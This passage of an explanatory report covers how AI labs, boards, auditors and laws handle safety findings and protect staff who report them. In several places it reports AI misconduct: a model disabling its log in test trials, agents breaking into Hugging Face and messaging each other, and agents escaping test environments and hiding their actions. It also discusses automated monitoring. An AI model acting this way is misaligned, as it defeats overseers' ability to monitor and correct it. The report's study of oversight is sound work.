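| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | The decision and the reports behind it | None directly; elects directors |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Not published | The safety argument for a model that reaches a critical level | Approval required |

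### OpenAI's advisers and directors

The Safety Advisory Group depends on the people it advises. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them, so a member who opposed two launches could lose the seat without anyone giving a reason. The framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

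There is a reasonable case for this design. A chief executive may listen more closely to a panel they have chosen, and yearly terms can bring in people who know the current models. The framework also makes softened findings easier to detect. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, apart from highly sensitive material. The tester who found six bad trials in 200 could use this to check whether the summary still included the finding. But the tester would have to think to ask, and a summary about capability levels and safeguards might leave out the switched-off log.

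The Safety and Security Committee has more power. Zico Kolter chairs it, and its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, the company agreed that the committee could halt a release, even if the model met OpenAI's own thresholds. Soon afterwards, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release.

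OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 requires staff to present important rule changes to this committee. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also see the changes, because they oversee these risks for the purposes of European law. The document refers readers to the older framework for launch decisions. Neither document lists findings that staff must send to the committee without being asked.

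The framework also has one rule that does not depend on persuading anyone. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Astra assessment of August 2026 tested this rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stricter security requirements that the company had just introduced, and reported that some Astra training already met them while many other Astra workloads remained paused. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI both wrote and judged them.

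The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of safety grades from a nonprofit, urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The group could then block a release rather than only advise on it. On its own, though, this change might only shift the contest to the choice of members, since leaders who could no longer overrule the group would have more reason to appoint people who rarely object. The veto would be a stronger check if someone else, such as the board committee, chose the members.

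### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide together whether a model's test results allow the company to proceed. Before going ahead, they must send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the test report and any feedback from reviewers. Staff can report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and the policy calls for a way to take complaints about the officer to the directors.

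In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard for a product team to ignore, but Kaplan also had a leading role in the research he was reviewing, so the reporting line was not independent.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. They can elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority, and they choose their own successors. The trust cannot block a launch. If the trustees thought management had ignored a safety finding, they could elect different directors, but that would take much longer than a release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

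Anthropic replaced the 2024 policy with version 3.0 in 2026. The Future of Life Institute praised the company's framework for its detail and its commitments to outside audits, but called on Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments". An officer can still report that a model has become dangerous, but if the policy does not commit the company to pausing in response, anyone who wants to continue has less to argue against.

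Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Before a general release of such a model, a governance body must judge the safety case (the written argument that the risk is acceptable) adequate. As written, this is a stronger gate than OpenAI's advisory group. The framework names the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council as examples of such bodies, but does not specify who appoints their members or whether the lab's chief executive can overrule them.

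In 2025 Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. All three worked for the lab whose models they reviewed. The planned transfer of King's team to global affairs would give at least one reviewer a manager outside the lab.

Other companies leave more to their executives. In 2025, Microsoft's framework gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Meta's gave it to senior leaders. xAI's August 2025 framework makes individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. A risk owner at least knows to handle warnings about that risk, while people at General Motors often didn't know which warnings were theirs to handle. But none of these frameworks gives a reviewer outside the chain of command the power to stop a release.

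### Separate or embedded safety teams

Boards and councils depend on the staff who do the testing, and companies disagree about where in the organization to place those staff. The *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a December 2023 policy recorded in the AGORA database of AI rules, set up both the Safety Advisory Group and a dedicated Preparedness team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July.

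OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times had described a similar arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams took over particular risks. The two accounts differ mainly on whether this still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI.

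The company described the change as streamlining, and it came shortly before an expected public share sale. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had given a fuller reason for putting safety staff under the research organization. Mark Chen wrote in a memo, which Zeff quoted in WIRED, that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Testers who work beside the people building a model can report their findings more directly and while the model is still easy to change. The Next Web added that a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

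The main argument against the change, given in the same article, is that no single team now sees every risk. This matters most when a danger falls into more than one category. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were both skilled at hacking and willing to ignore instructions, and specialists in either problem might have missed the other.

Repeated reorganization also disrupts the contacts staff rely on. According to The Next Web, the July change was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several senior people left that summer, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. Testers at OpenAI had to find out again who would listen to them, like the ethics staff who had lost their contacts in earlier reorganizations.

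The reporting line may matter more than where teams sit. Jain reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Glaese previously led alignment at OpenAI, so she knows the safety work well. But she is now responsible for both research progress and safety, and she can settle a conflict between them without the chief executive hearing about it. The Columbia accident investigators objected to a similar arrangement at NASA.

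Events since July provide some evidence for the company's side. On August 7, about a week after the reported breakup, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the worrying Astra results. The evaluations had come in over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. In September, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Testers under the new structure could evidently get a serious finding to the company's leaders quickly.

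However, the old team may have designed some of the tests, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach. The August finding also concerned cybersecurity, a risk the *Preparedness Framework* already tracked and had a threshold for. An odd result outside every named specialist's area would be a harder test of the new structure. The late-May observation that agents were leaving each other messages was such a result. It stalled while the Preparedness team still existed, so a separate team does not guarantee that such results will move forward either.

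### Ratings, expert opinion and banks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, produced by the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of what companies promise. It scored 12 companies' published rules against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power, banking and other risky industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score on governance, which covers boards, risk officers and audits, was 20%. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have reached 75%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

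Independent oversight was one of the weakest areas. Eight of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero for having an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found that phrases such as "may consider" left it unclear when a company would pause and who could veto a decision.

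These scores measure documents, not whether a chief executive listens to testers or a lab heeds its risk officer. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was any good, and they acknowledged that scoring involved judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published new rules. The low scores show that most companies have made few commitments that outsiders can hold them to, which is a different problem from warnings getting lost.

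Experts favored strict checks well before most of these frameworks existed. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 proposed practices, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice. Risk assessments before deployment and outside audits of models both had 98% support. People from AI labs agreed more strongly than academics, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2.

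Respondents were less sure about how to organize a company. About a quarter answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks. The survey also has limits. The researchers chose whom to invite, and respondents could support all 50 practices without deciding which were worth funding or delaying a launch for. The results show what these specialists wanted in 2023, but they cannot show whether any of the practices work.

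Banks offer evidence on the results of risk oversight, because many have had risk officers for years and their losses eventually become public. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 large American banking groups. The index included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

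Banks with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on the worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. These findings are the best statistical support for the idea that powerful internal reviewers reduce danger.

It is hard to tell whether powerful risk officers make banks safer. A cautious chief executive might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, in which case the officer would reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, but a new chief executive could change the officer's power and the bank's lending at once. Bias could also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take more risk may strengthen its controls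 first, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are.

The head of safety at an AI lab probably has a harder job than a bank's risk officer, who can often express a danger as an expected loss and compare it directly with the expected profit. A result such as six bad trials in 200 can't be converted into money that way. The index also measured the risk officer's rank and pay, which a lab could copy quite easily by making its head of safety one of its best-paid executives. But if much of that pay came in company shares, the head of safety would gain from launches, which is one of the conditions that weaken review in Landier and colleagues' model.

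### What a board can see for itself

A common objection to these arrangements is that a board sees only what staff send it. Employees write the reports that OpenAI's advisory group reads, and the committee of directors has to know enough to ask for more. According to Shivon Zilis, OpenAI's directors did not hear from the company about the release of ChatGPT. The objection is strongest when staff soften a finding, because a reassuring summary gives directors no reason to request the original.

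It is weaker for findings that someone deliberately hides, because even occasional checks can change what people choose to report. In the earlier worked example, a team with an internal rival disclosed its flaw once the chance of discovery passed 35%. A board can have that effect without reading everything, but it needs a way of checking that the team cannot predict or control.

One way is to give the committee direct access to test records. If its staff read 20 records chosen at random from the 200 trials, they would have a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six in which the model switched off its log. With 80 records, the chance would be about 96%. Reading 80 records at half an hour each would take a full working week, which is feasible for a committee with its own technical staff but not for directors who meet a few times a year.

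Automated monitoring could do some of this reading. OpenAI described a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at the same time, so no group has to decide whether to forward them. This removes the gap that delayed OpenAI's response to the agents' message board. But directors do not receive the alerts, and a monitor will miss behavior it has not been trained to recognize.

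Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules, and they usually answer to a board committee. They could also measure how often findings get lost, which interviews and testimony cannot do. An auditor could pick 30 findings at random from the safety team's records and check whether each one reached the report that leaders read before a launch. If one finding in ten went missing, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one lost finding, and if one in 20 did, a 79% chance.

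Auditors would still miss anything nobody wrote down, and they would need technical help to tell whether a summary had changed a finding's meaning. Microsoft's framework mentions independent internal audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to an assessment at least once a year, with a plan to correct any breach it finds of the European Union's code of practice. However, the legal department chooses which factors the assessment considers, and the framework does not require anyone to trace individual findings.

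Outside reviewers have less to fear from a product team, but the lab usually controls what they see. OpenAI did so when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for independent testing if the company decides a launch warrants it and a suitable tester is available. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning a Frontier Risk Council of cybersecurity specialists. Bloomberg described it as an advisory group that would work closely with the company's teams.

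Legislation could take some of these choices away from the labs. OpenAI has supported two California bills: SB 813, on a system for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. An auditor whom the lab picks and pays has much the same reason to avoid displeasing the lab as the ethics staff had. The benefit of such laws would therefore depend on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can demand the original test records.

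## Reporting duties and protection for staff who speak up

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The shares of one researcher who refused, Daniel Kokotajlo, were worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Such agreements silence the people best placed to explain afterward where a test result was held up between teams, though they do not stop teams from sharing results.

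In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

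Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how few details the group offered, but acknowledged that the agreements might explain why. Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint to The New York Times. He said some of his colleagues thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly, which Microsoft denied. Two years later, Rosie Campbell described under oath what appears to be the same release.

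### What OpenAI's policy covers

The current version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) dates from January 12, 2026. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in testing, weak safeguards and breaches of the *Preparedness Framework*. A concern about the model that switched off its log in six of 200 trials would easily qualify, because staff do not have to show that anyone broke a rule. Contractors and interns can also use the policy.

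OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, but they can go at any time to the Compliance department or to the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance consults specialists and may take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance's job is to establish whether the right people are making the decision "based on sufficient information".

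That standard distinguishes a finding that leaders overruled from one that never reached them. If Compliance learns that the right people knew about the six trials and chose to launch, it can close the case even though the tester still disagrees. If they did not know, it can tell them. But the policy sets no deadline for this. Reports of misconduct get an acknowledgment within two business days and usually an update within 30 days, while someone who raises a safety concern is promised only a notice when the review is over, which could be too late if the launch is two weeks away.

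Staff may also report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first. The policy's list of outside authorities does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

The omission of evaluators matters to the dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

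Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, noted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but the timing shows a practical problem. If employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they may share less than the company has promised.

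### Policies at other labs

OpenAI was the first leading lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. Anthropic later published one on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, Koch's group, considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of those available and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

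It also found gaps in the policy, which does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives, or how an employee can appeal. Employees also have no assurance that the company won't use attorney-client privilege to keep its discussions of a report out of court. At General Motors, lawyers held much of the information about failed airbags, so a reporting channel that runs through lawyers may not bring a danger to light.

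Comparing published policies can mislead, because a lab may have a good internal channel that it hasn't described publicly. California now requires every large developer to have an internal reporting channel.

### The law in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

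The act's whistleblower protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester who found a problem would normally qualify, but a product engineer who found the same problem by chance probably would not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. An analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that removed contractors from the protection and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

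A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The employee does not have to prove that the incident would happen.

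Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company would have had to report the breach only if it met another part of the definition, such as the clause on models that deceive their developer to subvert monitoring. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

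The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) sets a shorter deadline but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. Fines will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027.

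The RAISE Act's section headings don't mention protection for staff. New York employees can instead rely on the state's general labor law, which already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also lists yearly reminders of a company's whistleblower policy as a sign of a healthy attitude to risk.

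The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects far more people than SB 53 does, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. According to an appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive may also protect people who go to the press in limited circumstances, such as when an authority failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so a report about a danger that breaks no rule can fall outside it.

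The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill's two versions in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had cleared only a committee.

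| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | No section of its own on staff | Not applicable; the duty to report is the company's |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of EU law |
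| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | AI employees; the defense amendment adds contractors | Substantial and specific danger, or a breach of law |

### A tester's report under the California rules

Suppose the tester who found the six bad trials works for a large developer in California, and the launch is 14 days away. The tester sends the result to the product lead, who replies that the launch date will not change and does not forward the message.

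SB 53 may not protect a safety tester's message to a product lead. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. A product lead has no authority over a tester on the safety team and may not be a covered employee. The tester would be safer sending the same message to the head of the safety team, which is a reason to copy in a manager from the start.

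The tester must then decide what to allege. It would be hard to argue that a coding agent switching off its log in 3% of trials creates a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths. A breach of SB 53 may be easier to show. The act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the framework must describe how the company reviews test results when it decides whether to deploy a model. If the company promised in its framework to review such results and the product lead kept this one out of the review, the company may have broken the law, even if the flaw turns out to be minor. The tester has a weaker case if the framework doesn't cover this type of behavior or treats it as a subject for research.

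Two days after the product lead's reply, the tester uses the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires. The tester needs only a good-faith belief to do so. The company must send the tester monthly updates on its investigation and share the report with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the directors receive reports every 91 days and the launch is 12 days away, the chance that they receive this one before the launch is only 13%. The company can share urgent reports sooner, but the act doesn't require it to, so the directors will quite possibly learn about the finding only after the launch.

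The tester can also call the attorney general's hotline without waiting for the company. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, but SB 53 contains no procedure for stopping a launch.

SB 53 requires the company to publish a transparency report by the launch date, summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. This is one of the few rules anywhere that bear on softened findings. It would not cover every reassuring summary, since the person who wrote "no blocking issues" may have believed it. The tester's original note would then be important evidence of what the company knew.

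Whether the six trials are themselves reportable depends partly on the purpose of the test. SB 53 counts deception that undermines a developer's monitoring as an incident only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that disables its log during an ordinary coding test could meet the first condition, but not if the test was designed to elicit that.

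If the company fires the tester, the tester can sue, but must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the tester anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the firing would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. These rules address the common difficulty of establishing why someone was fired. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

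### Confidential reporting in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known attempt to get competitors to share safety information. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

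The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has paid for the system since 1976, but NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report to an agency that cannot fine them or suspend their licenses. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, it involved no crime or accident, and the person has had no other violation in five years.

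NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one, which suggests that people in aviation trust the system. This record can't be used to work out how many crashes the system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. Voluntary reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, since some people are more willing to report than others.

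An AI version of the aviation reporting system could reduce the harm from rivalry between teams. If a neutral office could keep a rival from learning whose model had a flaw, the team in the earlier worked example would disclose once the chance of discovery passed 25% instead of 35%. But hiding the source is much harder in a lab, where a report about an unreleased model may point to a single team, than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft. The aviation system also works because a pilot's report rarely delays a valuable product. A report in a lab could delay a launch, and waiving a fine would not compensate the product team for that.

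### How often companies retaliate

AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues on corporate retaliation cases brought under federal whistleblower laws. In more than 90% of these cases, the employee had reported the problem internally. AIWI warns that internal reporting may therefore increase an employee's risk. The figure does not prove this, because most people who report a problem may well tell their employer first.

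Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 employees report a problem inside their companies and 50 go to a regulator. If companies punish 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, that makes 95 internal cases and 10 external ones. Internal reporters would make up just over 90% of the cases even though each faced half the risk. To compare the risk of the two routes, researchers would also need to know how many people used each one without being punished. The figure also leaves out employees who suffered retaliation but never brought a case.

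Employees who keep a complaint within the company are not necessarily safe from retaliation, and the law can increase their risk. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. SB 53 avoids this problem by protecting covered employees who tell their managers.

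### What four labs shared with METR

Companies sometimes disclose sensitive information when the law doesn't require it. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make such deployments hard to shut down, but expected that to change within months.

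According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. So four competing companies were willing to let the same outsider, METR, see some of their bad news, and METR could look for patterns that no single company could see.

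The terms limit what readers can infer from this. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its private information, and all could redact or anonymize that information, but none could veto the report. METR admitted that it needed good relationships with the companies and had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These concessions probably made it easier for competitors to take part, but they prevent readers from learning which lab handles warnings worst.

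OpenAI had taken part in a study that warned of exactly this kind of risk in general terms, yet a specific warning, the late-May observation about the agents' message board, still stalled inside the company. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, with access to training data and the right to interview staff. Interviews would address what people at the company had known, a question METR's own investigation of the breach left open.

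### Objections to these rules

A duty to report can encourage people to write less down. If a written result may reach a regulator, a manager can suggest a phone call instead, or a team can put off the test that would confirm its suspicion. California's deadline is vulnerable to such delay because it runs from the discovery of an incident, and a company can be slow to decide that it has discovered one. New York's deadline is better because it also runs from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Neither rule helps if staff avoid learning the facts. The remedy is to require the test and to protect people who report that nobody ran it. OpenAI's policy does count gaps in testing as a safety concern.

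Wider sharing can also leak trade secrets or dangerous knowledge. A report on how a model helped design a pathogen could help an attacker. Wider access to intelligence after September 11 led to a large leak of diplomatic cables. State lawmakers have responded by limiting who can see reports. California exempts incident reports and employees' reports from its public records law, and restricts reports on internal models to officials who need to know. New York's incident reports will also be exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Narayan (2026) proposed in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

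This reply is convincing about leaks, but if the public cannot read the reports, it has to trust officials to notice when a company sends too few. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries with the details anonymized and combined. These could show how many reports arrived, but probably not whether a particular lab ignored one.

The hardest objection to answer is that protection does little when the danger is lawful. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned the government, because no rule clearly prohibited the risk. SB 53 covers some lawful dangers, but only catastrophic ones. Grassley's bill would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a standard that federal law has long applied to government employees.

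A lower threshold would protect more people who warn of dangers that break no law, but it would not require anyone to act on their warnings. In California, a lab's leaders can read a tester's note, keep the tester on staff and launch on schedule, as long as they follow the framework that the company itself wrote and published and do not mislead the public about the risk.
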